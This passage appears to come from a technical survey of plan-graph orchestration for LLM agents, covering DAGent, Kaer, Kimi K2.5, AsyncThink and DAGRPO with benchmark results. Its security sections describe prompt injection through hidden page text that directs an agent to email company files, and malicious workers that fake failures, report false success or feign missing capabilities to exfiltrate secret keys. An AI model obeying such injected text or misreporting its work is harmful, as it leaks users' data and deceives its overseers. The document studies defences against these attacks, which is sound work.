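The idea comes from least-commitment planning, the policy behind Sacerdoti's procedural net. *Plan-Space Planning* (Nau, 2004) applies it to the objects that steps use as well as to their order. A planner that decides too early may try many orderings of the same actions before finding that none works. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) contrasts refinement, which builds a plan by adding actions and constraints, with retraction, which removes earlier ones. Many planning researchers at the time thought least commitment was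 the most efficient strategy for most problems, though some had begun to test that belief.

These planners left decisions open while searching for a plan, but they normally finished the plan before execution began. The delay was meant to avoid wasted search, not to make use of results, so the older work does not show that an agent should wait for results. A plan graph already delays decisions in this way, since it leaves independent steps unordered and uses placeholders for values not yet known. Incremental growth goes further by leaving the steps themselves undecided.

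The second and fourth premises are the easiest to dispute. The supplier plan covers the whole job without guessing which supplier is cheaper, because it uses the placeholder `$D.cheaper`. A planner has to guess only when a result could change which steps the job needs. Waiting also delays the job, because a planner that grows the graph must be called before each batch. The supplier job has four batches (the three fetches, then D, E and F), so it needs four calls instead of the one needed for a fixed plan. If each call takes a minute, the memo is ready at minute 20 instead of minute 17.

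### How early plans go wrong

The planner may treat a guess as a fact. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models searched nine rooms for a coin without a map. In some versions, they received statistics about the layout, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of layouts. Models that had to write a formal description of the map tended to include the most likely connections as if they were certain. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes put a connection back after the player had found that it did not exist.

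A full plan can also contain unnecessary branches. One of DAGent's test questions asks for a person who studied in Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, taught at the African university, and built a venue that turned 25 between 2015 and 2020. A planner that writes the whole plan first might assign a separate worker to each clue, even though one good search could identify the person and make the other branches unnecessary. Such branches are sometimes still worth including, as with the early check of both suppliers' delivery terms.

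Sometimes the plan lacks a step, and nothing during the run reveals the gap. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked a team of agents to summarize a month of customer complaints split between a mailbox and a document store. The first plan did not include reading all the sources. Every step succeeded, and the system replanned only after failures, so it never corrected the omission.

Patching a plan can preserve a bad division of the job. The supplier plan compares prices and then checks the cheaper supplier's delivery terms. Suppose A shows that supplier 1 charges more for delivery than for the goods. The agent should now compare total costs, so it needs both delivery charges before the comparison in D. A planner that only patches the graph may add a lookup of supplier 1's charge and change nothing else, because no step has failed. D then compares supplier 1's total cost with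 supplier 2's price before delivery. This example is invented, and it is unclear how often real planners make this mistake.

Finally, a full plan includes the step that writes the answer, and a missing dependency can let that step start before all the evidence has been collected. If the planner adds a price lookup for a third supplier but does not connect it to D, the scheduler will start D, E and F without waiting for the new price.

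### DAGent's growth loop

Liu, Sun and Tan's DAGent avoids writing a full plan. It starts with an empty graph and repeats three operations:

1. The planner gives each node in the last batch a status.
2. The planner adds a new batch of nodes, which may depend only on nodes that already have a status.
3. Workers carry out the batch in parallel.

The loop ends once the planner has added an answer node and that node has run. The answer node must be alone in its batch, so no search can still be running when it starts. The planner has to write the first batch from the request alone, so it keeps that batch small. It never deletes or rewires a node, and it can run for at most 30 rounds.

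Success means the worker found the information with high confidence and took it from real search results. Uncertain means the finding needs checking, and Not Found means a proper search turned up nothing relevant. After an Uncertain or Not Found result, the planner must add a node that tries a different search. It copies all earlier queries for that subtask into the new instruction so the worker does not repeat them. After the third attempt, the planner accepts the gap and moves on.

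For a question like the one about the venue, the planner's prompt recommends searching for candidates first, running several searches at once with two or three clues in each. The planner then adds a node for each condition a candidate must meet. A planner working in advance could use a placeholder for a candidate's name, but it would have to guess how many candidates the searches would find.

In the tests with Qwen3-32B, the planner marked 54.3% of nodes on BrowseComp-Plus, and about a third on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, as Uncertain or Not Found. First batches did reasonably well given that the planner had seen no results, with 61.9% of their nodes succeeding across the three benchmarks and retries turning 44.4% of the others into successes. However, a node can succeed even when the plan is wrong, as with the discontinued product.

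DAGent can still commit to an answer too early at the end of a run. Its planner prompt states that every question has an answer and that a reply such as "Insufficient information" is wrong. This makes sense for a benchmark whose questions all have answers, but it could lead DAGent to give a confident recommendation based on little evidence to a user whose second supplier has dropped the product.

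### Growing the graph or patching it

Liu, Sun and Tan compared DAGent with two versions of it that plan in advance. The plan-then-patch version writes the whole graph, including the answer node, before any work begins. After each batch it can retry a weak node or add a new one. The fixed version writes one plan and never changes it. All three used Qwen3-32B, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

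| Version | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental growth | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 55.9 |
| Plan-then-patch | 42.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| One fixed plan | 33.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 43.7 |

The version that grew its plan incrementally answered 193 of the 353 questions correctly, the version that patched its plan answered 176, and the version with a fixed plan answered 149. Patching therefore recovered 27 of the 44 answers that the fixed plan lost relative to incremental growth. As in the budget experiment with Multi-Agent Computer Use, being able to change the plan at all made the biggest difference. Some of that difference may come from retries, which the fixed version lacks.

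The advantage of growing over patching is less certain. The gap is 17 questions, and each version ran only once. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Because the runs used the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might show whether the difference is real, but the paper does not report one. Growing did come out ahead on all three benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring.

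Plan-then-patch also used more resources. Each cell in the next table gives the average for incremental growth, then the average for plan-then-patch. An unused node has no path to the answer node.

| Benchmark | Tokens per task | Minutes per task | Nodes | Unused nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1.20M → 1.68M | 9.0 → 12.2 | 11.8 → 17.6 | 25% → 40% |
| GAIA | 0.66M → 0.85M | 7.7 → 9.7 | 5.4 → 7.3 | 20% → 30% |
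| xbench-DeepSearch | 0.44M → 0.52M | 6.3 → 7.8 | 4.9 → 6.2 | 18% → 25% |

Plan-then-patch used 40%, 29% and 18% more tokens than incremental growth on the three benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, its average graph had roughly seven unused nodes, compared with three for incremental growth. Plan-then-patch's unused nodes must all have come from the first plan, because the software automatically connects every patch to the answer node. There are no token figures for the fixed plan, which needed far fewer planner calls than either of the other methods.

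The team that built DAGent also built the baseline it was compared with, which can add nodes but cannot remove a waiting one. The baseline therefore has to run every branch of its first plan, even after a finding has made a branch pointless. Liu, Sun and Tan argue that allowing deletion would close only part of the gap with DAGent, because deleting a node saves nothing once it has run. They also tested FlowSearch, another team's plan-then-patch system, which can delete nodes. FlowSearch averaged 52.6% and used more tokens and time than DAGent on every benchmark. By the same count as before, DAGent's lead over FlowSearch was only 12 questions, and the two systems differ in other ways besides when they plan.

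Better models may also make early plans less of a problem. With Qwen3-32B, DAGent beat Flash-Searcher by 10.6 points on GAIA. With GPT-5 and a larger set of GAIA questions, it led by about three points. The comparison is loose because Flash-Searcher's GPT-5 score comes from its own paper, and nobody repeated the growth-versus-patching test with GPT-5.

### A study in which long plans did as well

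In the coin-finding study, the length of the plan made little difference to accuracy. The model knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. Huang and colleagues compared short plans with long ones. For short plans, the model used only connections the player had seen, planned as far as an unexplored room, and extended the plan once the player got there. For long plans, it guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route to the coin, and replanned from the player's current position when the game rejected a move.

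The researchers ran 100 layouts with DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table averages the results for the three models when they wrote the moves themselves.

| Commitment | Coins found | Failed attempts per game | Model calls per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Long, without statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Long, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Long at first, then short, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

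When the models had to guess blindly, long commitments saved few calls and caused many failures. With the statistics, long commitments needed 42% fewer calls than short ones, but the player still hit a dead end once or twice per game. The mixed strategy, which switched to short commitments after repeated failures, had fewer failures than long commitments throughout and needed only a few more calls.

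In a second test, the models had to move household objects between rooms, using common sense rather than statistics to judge where people keep things. Long commitments again needed about a third fewer calls with DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but caused more failures.

The statistics in the coin game were better than a real agent could expect, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same layouts they used for testing. They also withheld the statistics from models making short commitments, since using them would itself count as a commitment. Some of the 42% saving may therefore come from better information rather than from planning further ahead.

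Several differences explain why these results differ so much from DAGent's. Both strategies in the coin game could replan, so the comparison is closer to growing a plan versus patching one than to growing a plan versus keeping it fixed. Nearly every game ended with the coin found, so neither strategy could be much more accurate than the other. Accuracy varied more when the models had to describe the household task formally for a planning program to solve. Long commitments solved more of these tasks than short ones with DeepSeek-Flash (75% versus 63%) but fewer with Qwen3.8-27B (26% versus 30%).

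The coin game also exposes wrong guesses quickly. In 809 planning rounds, a move took the player to a different room from the one in the plan. In 805 of those rounds, the game rejected a later move in the same plan, which showed the model that its map was wrong. A web search rarely gives such a clear signal. If an agent looks up the wrong person, it will probably still find a page with plausible facts.

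The two studies' results also differ on which approach is more efficient. In the coin game, long plans saved model calls. The player makes one move at a time and stops at the first rejected move, so the rest of a bad plan wastes only the tokens used to write it. In the plan graph, long plans wasted workers' time because several branches could run before anyone knew whether the job needed them.

Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments when the agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, as when browsing a familiar website. They recommend short ones when a failed action has serious consequences, as in a laboratory protocol, but they did not test either setting.

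### Agreement between runs is not evidence of a good plan

It would be useful to detect from inside the model that an agent has settled on an approach too early. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried something related. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each in a ReAct loop. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. For each question they then calculated the average similarity between pairs of runs:

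similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state in run i, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Questions whose states were more similar across runs also tended to have runs that varied less in length (r = −0.35).

Much of this link arises because runs that retrieved similar text had similar hidden states and behaved alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63), and the hidden states added no predictive power once the researchers controlled for the full text. The link was also absent on hard questions.

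The measure could not distinguish good commitments from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that it detects stability rather than correctness and cannot show that a commitment was premature.

They also inserted a prompt after the third step that told the model to commit to a strategy. With this prompt, run lengths varied 28% less than with equally long filler text, but accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was 90.8% with the prompt, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither. So a developer who samples several plans and finds that they agree has learned little about whether the plan is right.

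### What a fixed plan offers

The oldest reason to plan everything in advance is to make fewer model calls. ReWOO needed only one call to write the plan and one to write the answer, no matter how many tools ran in between. This still matters for routine jobs whose steps rarely change, such as a monthly supplier comparison.

People can also review and approve a fixed plan before it runs. A manager can read the six supplier nodes, see that none of them places an order, and later compare the plan with what happened. Graph Harness keeps part of this benefit by freezing each version of the plan while it runs. DAGent also leaves a good record, because it never deletes or rewires a node, and Liu, Sun and Tan use that record in their training method, DAGRPO. But DAGent's full graph exists only once the work is over, so a manager can't use it to object to a step beforehand.

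The strongest reason to fix a plan early is security. Web pages, emails and documents can contain text meant to give an agent new instructions, an attack called prompt injection. For example, supplier 2's page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to email the company's files to a certain address. If a model reads the page and then chooses the next step, it may follow that instruction.

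A planner that writes the plan before the agent reads the page cannot be influenced in this way. The CaMeL defense therefore derives the plan only from the user's request, which it treats as trusted input. Security researchers call this approach the plan-then-execute pattern. A hostile page can still change what a step returns, but it can't add an email step to a plan that has none.

The protection covers only the choice of steps. Supplier 2's page could list a false price, which would change `$D.cheaper` and so whose terms E checks. It could also put misleading text into the memo. If the worker that reads the page is a whole agent with access to email, text on the page may cause that agent to send the files without any change to the plan. Each worker should therefore have only the tools its node requires.

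Growing the plan incrementally gives up the main protection of a fixed plan, because the planner reads the workers' summaries before writing new steps. A hidden instruction that survives in a summary could influence every later step. Liu, Sun and Tan did not test DAGent against such attacks.

Mallick and colleagues argue that a plan made in advance with a branch for every possible event would be too complex to analyze, or so permissive that an attacker could exploit it.

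### How Kaer replans without reading workers' reports

Kaer, Mallick and colleagues' system, lets the planner change the plan but keeps the workers' text from reaching the planner. The researchers assume that any worker may be malicious, while the planner, the scheduling software and the tool servers are trustworthy. For the planner, a malicious worker poses much the same problem as an honest one that passes on text from a hostile page. Kaer's plans are lists of steps that run one at a time, although a step can use the results of several earlier ones.

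The user first decides which capabilities the task may use, and the planner writes a minimal plan. A separate gateway blocks any call to a tool that the current step does not permit. If a step fails, the process is as follows:

1. The worker chooses one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted".
2. The planner receives those reasons, with suggested repairs. It also sees the request, the current plan and earlier repairs, but nothing that a worker has written.
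3. The planner proposes a repair using seven operations. It can run a step again, change its instruction, capabilities or worker, insert or remove a step, or change which results a step receives.
4. Software checks that the new plan leaves finished steps alone, uses only permitted capabilities and sends results only to workers allowed to receive them. Any extra capability needs the user's approval.

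A fixed repair budget limits how many failures can lead to a new plan.

In one of the paper's examples, a malicious coding agent fails on purpose. If it can explain the failure in its own words, it tells the planner to run a planted script, which sends the user's secret access keys to an outside address. In Kaer, the agent can only report that data is missing, and the planner decides where to get it.

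To test the system, the researchers created Cintra, a benchmark of 14 tasks that each contain an obstacle not mentioned in the request, such as a broken document reader. They ran each task five times with honest agents, and also ran 820 trials in which one agent pursued one of 14 harmful goals. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Magentic-One is a multi-agent system with no defense of this kind. ControlValve writes rules from the request before the run and blocks whatever breaks them.

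| System | Tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Kaer, with failure reports in free text | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |

Replacing free text with the fixed list blocked many more attacks, but seven fewer of the 70 honest runs succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the list blocked more attacks without lowering the completion rate. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kaer completed 41.4% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for Magentic-One. Its lead over ControlValve in blocked attacks also shrank to about one percentage point.

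With the two GPT models, Kaer could reliably do only eight of the 14 tasks. Most of the others depended on a fact that came up during the run, such as where some data was stored. A worker can report that it did not find the data, but the fixed list gives it no way to pass on a clue about where to look. DAGent's planner uses findings like these to choose its next batch.

Most of the remaining attacks did not involve replanning. A malicious worker could report success and include in its result an instruction that the next worker might follow. It could also do nothing and report "Done". With GPT-5.6 Sol, this second attack succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer and in none against Magentic-One, whose planner reads every reply.

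The researchers then added a model that checks each successful result and can reject it only by choosing from the same list of reasons. When the malicious worker always reported success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models. It also raised the number of tasks completed in honest runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 29 to 38 out of 70, because workers using that model often reported success when their results were wrong.

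A worker can still use the list dishonestly. It can falsely report that it lacks a capability so that the planner gives its step to another agent, or keep reporting missing inputs to receive other workers' results. The user's policies limit what it can obtain this way, and the repair budget limits how often it can try.

A developer could also fix only part of the plan. If the supplier job ended with a deposit, the planner could add searches freely, while software kept the payment node, the maximum amount and the list of approved recipients as the user had set them. A hostile page might still mislead the agent about a price, but it could not add a second payment or send the money to an unapproved recipient.

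## Training models to plan in graphs

Most planners learn what a good graph looks like only from their prompt. A developer can instead train the model, rewarding it for plans that lead to right answers or finish sooner.

### Why a prompt may not be enough

A model prompted to work in parallel may still run everything in sequence. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, had GPT-4o write examples of problems divided among several workers. In most of them, the model either ran the workers one at a time or started them all before collecting any results. A model can also start workers that have nothing useful to do, which makes a plan look parallel without saving any time.

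In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts with high rewards.

A team of agents may make dozens of decisions before it produces one right or wrong answer. Training therefore requires working out which decisions to reward, a problem called credit assignment.

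### How Kimi K2.5 learns to use workers

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a planner that can call tools itself or create workers and give each a subtask. Training changes only the planner. The workers are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the planner treats their output like a search result.

Training only the planner makes credit assignment easier. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each worker did, but if the workers don't change, training only has to measure how well the planner used them. Moonshot also found this approach more stable than training the planner and workers together. To save computation, it began with small workers and switched to larger ones later.

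The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the planner for creating workers, because otherwise it can settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But a planner could earn this reward by creating workers without dividing the task sensibly, which the report calls spurious parallelism. The second term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding completed subtasks, though it cannot catch every case, since workers can also complete subtasks that are easy but pointless. The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only r_perf counts by the end.

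The training tasks also encourage the model to work in parallel, although no prompt includes an instruction to do so. Many tasks require searching a large number of independent sources or downloading many files, which a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit.

### Counting critical steps

Moonshot limits each run by its critical steps instead of its total steps. It divides the run into stages. In each stage t, the planner takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of workers:

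critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the planner takes in stage t, and S_sub,i,t is the number worker i takes in that stage. Of the workers in each stage, only the one with the most steps counts, so this is the critical path length, in steps, of a plan that runs in waves.

Suppose each minute of the three fetches in the supplier job is one step, and the planner uses one step to start the workers.

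| How the planner divides the fetches | Longest worker | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does A, B and C | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| One does A and C, another does B | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Three workers, one fetch each | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Three workers, plus a fourth that repeats A | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Four workers, two of which do half of B each | 4 | 5 | 12 |

The third worker doesn't lower the number of critical steps, because the work still can't finish until B does. The planner can lower the count further only by splitting B. Repeating A doesn't raise the count either, so counting only critical steps neither rewards the planner for creating a useless worker nor penalizes it for the wasted work. A developer who pays for every token would want to count total steps as well.

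### What Kimi K2.5 gained

Moonshot compared the trained planner and its workers with a single Kimi K2.5 agent. WideSearch requires an agent to collect many facts, and its score combines precision and recall. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to reward parallel work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Planner with workers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

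Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from keeping the planner's history short, since workers return only their relevant findings. A single agent that discarded its history when it grew too long scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the planner with workers.

On WideSearch, the planner with workers was faster than the single agent by a factor that grew with the target score, rising from 3 times as fast at reaching 30% to 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. The technical report describes the saving as execution time, but Kimi's announcement describes it as a reduction in critical steps. These measures can differ because a step takes longer when it waits for a slow website.

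These comparisons do not separate the effect of training from the effect of having workers. A third column with results for an untrained planner using the same workers would have been useful. Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, which suggests that training helped, but the main text describes no experiment that removes r_parallel or r_finish.

Kimi K2.5 is still the best-documented industrial example of a trained planner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 papers and systems and called Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding products run agents in parallel, but have not said whether they train models to coordinate those agents.

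### Fork and join in AsyncThink

Chi and colleagues applied a similar idea to a model's own reasoning. In their method, AsyncThink, one model plays both an organizer and its workers, and none of them uses tools. The organizer has two special actions:

- **Fork** gives a worker a question. The organizer continues thinking while the worker does.
- **Join** asks for that worker's answer. If the worker hasn't finished, the organizer waits, and the answer then becomes part of its text.

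In one puzzle, the model had to find four ways of making 888 from a set of numbers. The organizer assigned a worker to search for solutions based on multiplication and tried other combinations itself. After joining the worker's results, it counted the solutions still missing and forked again. The forks and joins form a directed acyclic graph, which the organizer writes as it works.

Training began with examples from GPT-4o. To stop the model from copying GPT-4o's two usual patterns, Chi and colleagues chose random sequences of forks and joins and had GPT-4o follow them. These examples taught the format but not how to use it, and the model still solved none of the number puzzles. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

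R = R_A + λ · min(η/c, τ)/τ

R_A rewards correct answers, η is the average number of agents working at once, and c is the number available. An invalid action, such as joining a worker that does not exist, receives a fixed penalty instead. τ caps the reward for parallel work because keeping agents busy is easier than finding the right answer. Unlike Moonshot, Chi and colleagues trained the organizer and workers together and gave them all the same credit.

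The tests used a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from two mathematics competitions. "Parallel" means four independent attempts followed by a vote. Latency is the number of tokens on the longest chain of dependent work, not a time in seconds.

| Method | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, latency | AMC 2023, correct | AMC 2023, latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 35.3% | 2,048 | 67.0% | 2,001 |
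| Parallel | 38.7% | 2,048 | 72.8% | 2,031 |
| AsyncThink | 38.7% | 1,468 | 73.3% | 1,460 |

AsyncThink matched the accuracy of parallel attempts on AIME with 28% lower latency. The baselines averaged almost exactly their limit of about 2,000 tokens, so many of their attempts probably ended before the model finished reasoning. When Chi and colleagues varied the limits, AsyncThink still achieved a better balance of accuracy and latency.

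Without the reward for parallel work, accuracy on the AMC problems fell from 73.3% to 71.3%, and latency rose from 1,460 to 1,933. Skipping the initial examples lowered accuracy further, to 54.9%, and the model learned to fork but never had more than one agent working at a time. Another reward, meant to encourage new forks that built on earlier results, sometimes made the model return to nearly sequential work.

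AsyncThink does not always reduce latency. A model trained on the number puzzles solved 89.4% of small Sudoku grids, compared with 65.7% for sequential thinking, but its latency was 39% higher.

### Learning from example graphs

AsyncThink's organizer never writes out a full graph before it starts. *GAP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write one first for questions that need several searches. To find the populations of the French and German capitals, for example, the model writes two searches for the capitals and two for the populations of the cities those searches return. Software then runs the graph in waves, first the capital searches, then the population searches.

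GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Wu and colleagues removed very long examples and those with fewer than three searches, and kept six parallel examples for every four sequential ones so that the model would learn both. About 7,000 remained. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This reward does not directly reflect speed or graph quality, so the model must have learned to work in parallel mainly from the examples.

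On four sets of multi-step questions, the trained model averaged 36.7% correct, only 0.9 points more than AFM-RL-3B, the best rival of the same size. Efficiency improved more, with the trained model needing 1.78 turns per question on HotpotQA, compared with 2.27 for AFM-RL-3B, and finishing a batch in 168 seconds instead of 248. (The paper's table lists the slower figures under AFM-RL-3B, but its text attributes them to another rival, Search-R1.) The two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not show how much the graphs contributed.

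### Rewarding a partly correct graph

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which edge was wrong. Lu, Liu and Dong (2025) could score the graph itself in *OrchDAG* because they created each graph before its question. Their software starts with real tools and generates more to fill a randomly selected graph shape. Each generated tool needs an output from an earlier one, usually under a different field name. A language model then writes a request that the graph would satisfy, and the software adds irrelevant tools as distractions.

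Models that relied on prompts did poorly on the resulting problems. GPT-4o produced the exact graph 18% of the time with no examples and 24% with three. Claude 4 reached at most 23%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 3%.

For training, Lu and colleagues measured how many edits would turn the model's graph g into the correct graph g*:

R_DAG = 1 − GED(g, g*) / (GED(g, ∅) + GED(g*, ∅))

GED stands for graph edit distance, the cost of adding, deleting or changing nodes and edges, and ∅ is an empty graph. Suppose every edit costs 1. The supplier plan has six nodes and six edges. Adding the false edge A → B gives a reward of 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. Leaving out D → E and setting E to check supplier 1 requires two corrections, so the reward is 1 − 2/23 = 0.91. Like F1, this reward scores the false edge and the more harmful missing edge almost the same.

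Even so, partial credit made learning possible. With it, Qwen2.5-7B produced the exact graph for 23% of single requests after 15 training steps and 40% after 45. When only a perfect graph earned a reward, accuracy was still zero after 15 steps. Training compared eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of being perfect, all eight fail 85% of the time. Without partial credit, those eight attempts earn the same reward, so training cannot favor the one that came closest.

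The 40% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 24%, because GPT-4o's test also included follow-up requests. On those, the trained model scored 16% to 35%, depending on the type of request. According to Lu and colleagues, it lost the most accuracy when a tool had failed or when the new request depended on earlier results, both of which require replanning. Their graphs also leave out dependencies that pass through shared files, so training on them would not teach a model that testing must wait for editing.

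### Full credit and half credit in DAGRPO

Nobody has a correct graph for an open-ended research question, so Liu, Sun and Tan based their training method, DAGRPO, on the graph that DAGent had built by the end of each run. They used Qwen3-8B for both the planner and the workers, and trained both roles.

Ordinary outcome-only training gives every worker in a successful run the same reward, including workers whose findings the answer never used. DAGRPO distinguishes between them. R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

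- A worker receives R if a path leads from its node to the answer node.
- Any other worker receives 0.5R.
- The planner receives R, minus 0.3 for each turn that breaks a planning rule, up to five turns.

In a failed run, no worker receives anything, whether or not the answer used its output. An unused worker may have found the right evidence, so Liu, Sun and Tan did not want to discourage its search more than the other workers' searches.

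Training then compares each worker's reward with the average across several attempts at the same question, so the effect of half credit depends on how the other attempts went. Suppose two attempts use four workers each, and only one attempt succeeds, with an answer that uses the output of three of its workers. The average reward is 3.5/8, or 0.44. The unused worker's 0.5 is slightly above that, so training still encourages what it did. If the other attempt succeeds in the same way, the average rises to 0.88, and training discourages what the unused worker did.

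The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 46.6 | 60.0 | 48.9 |
| Outcome only | 46.0 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| DAGRPO, full credit for every worker | 47.3 | 51.5 | 64.0 | 54.3 |
| DAGRPO, no credit for unused workers | 44.0 | 49.5 | 61.0 | 51.5 |
| DAGRPO | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 56.2 |

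DAGRPO averaged 56.2%, about three points more than outcome-only training of the same model. Part of that gain came from penalizing invalid plans. Giving every worker full credit lowered the average by about two points, which is the best estimate of how much the graph-based credit added. The evidence for this estimate is weaker than for the overall gain because the full-credit version had only one training run, while DAGRPO and outcome-only training had three each. Giving unused workers no credit was worse than ignoring the graph, probably because it discouraged reasonable searches that happened not to help.

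### Why reaching the answer is not proof

This kind of credit requires that the final graph accurately records what each worker read. DAGent's graph does, because the planner only adds nodes and connects each new node to its predecessors before that node runs.

Deleting a node would make the graph an inaccurate record of which results led to the answer. Suppose one worker finds a list of suppliers, a second chooses one from it, and the planner then deletes the first worker's node. The answer relied on the list, but the first worker gets only half credit because no path now connects it to the answer. Conversely, adding an edge to a node that has already run gives full credit for a result that no worker read. A system that edits its graph could avoid both problems by saving a separate record of each node's inputs.

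Even in an accurate graph, a path shows only that information could have reached the answer. If both suppliers charge in the same currency, C's exchange rate changes nothing, but C still gets full credit because the rate passes through D to the memo. A worker can also contribute without a path to the answer. DAGent's planner reads every result, so if B discovers that supplier 2 has dropped the product, the planner might add a search for a third supplier. Unless the planner connects B to that search or to something else that feeds the memo, B gets half credit for the most important finding of the run. Liu, Sun and Tan accept that a path is only a proxy for a contribution.

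A planner might also try to exploit the rule by connecting every worker to the answer. It would gain nothing directly, because its own reward does not depend on how many workers are connected. Training showed no sign of this strategy, since the share of unused workers fell but stayed well above zero, and the graphs became smaller.

A more direct test is to change part of the plan and see whether the result gets worse. *COLLATOR* (2026) makes changes such as deleting a dependency or reducing a worker's capacity. On three sets of exam and mathematics questions, ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores by 5.9 to 11.8 points, and this method added another 0.8 to 1.2 points and cut the workers' tokens by 10% to 32%. It needs extra runs during training, which it reduces by reusing stored results. Liu, Sun and Tan avoided this approach because removing one node from a research graph means rerunning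 every later node that used its findings.

*E³-Orch* (2026) instead compares alternative decisions by the planner. It tries several plans from the same point in a run and scores the results on performance, cost and whether the plan was executable. Like Moonshot's method, it trains only the planner.

As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained a planner to decide when to stop. DAGRPO trains this decision indirectly, because the planner ends the run by adding the answer node and earns its reward only if the answer is right. But this reward gives the planner no incentive to stop early when a question can't be answered.

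## When a plan graph beats a single agent loop

A plan graph needs planner calls, extra workers and scheduling software, so it has to outperform a single agent by enough to justify these additions. Whether it does depends heavily on the task.

### Long tasks and short ones

Koh and colleagues compared their MACU system with a single agent running Qwen3.6-27B, the same model MACU's workers use. They tested MACU with two planners, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B. Each cell gives the success rate and the median time per task.

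| Benchmark | Single agent | MACU, Qwen planner | MACU, Opus planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8%, 26.6 min | 44.9%, 14.2 min | 48.5%, 21.4 min |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2%, 18.5 min | 52.4%, 23.6 min | 55.6%, 33.6 min |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8%, 39.0 min | 23.8%, 61.0 min | 29.5%, 55.2 min |
| Odysseys | 8.5%, 162.4 min | 32.0%, 116.3 min | 34.0%, 110.3 min |

With the Opus planner, the success rate on Odysseys quadrupled and the median task time fell by about a third. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate rose by only 3.4 points and the median task time almost doubled.

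Many Odysseys tasks divide into independent pieces. For a TV watchlist, the planner sent three workers to check Hulu, Wikipedia and the Star Trek site Memory Alpha at the same time. Online-Mind2Web tasks, by contrast, are mostly sequential. One task was to find the newest report on digital trends in China's finance and insurance industry, and the final graph had one search, three variants of it and a step to choose the best evidence. Such variants can succeed when the first search fails, but they take time, as does every planner call that the next worker has to wait for.

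A task that divides well can still take longer with a plan graph. On WebTailBench-v2, success on price comparisons rose from 3.7% to 33.9%, but the median time for the whole benchmark rose by 16 minutes, partly because of the planner's reviews. OSWorld tasks took less time even though most of their graphs were short chains, perhaps because the planner ended attempts that a single agent would have continued.

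The success rates make the improvement on Odysseys look larger than it was, because a task counts as a success only if the agent meets every requirement. The average share of requirements met rose from 42.1% to 62.3%. The success rate rose from 22.2% to 82.2% on easy tasks but only from 1.8% to 9.2% on hard ones. Dividing a task probably helps little if one of the pieces is too hard for any worker.

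### Planner, computation, attempts or graph

MACU differs from the single agent in several ways besides its graph, and any of them could explain the results.

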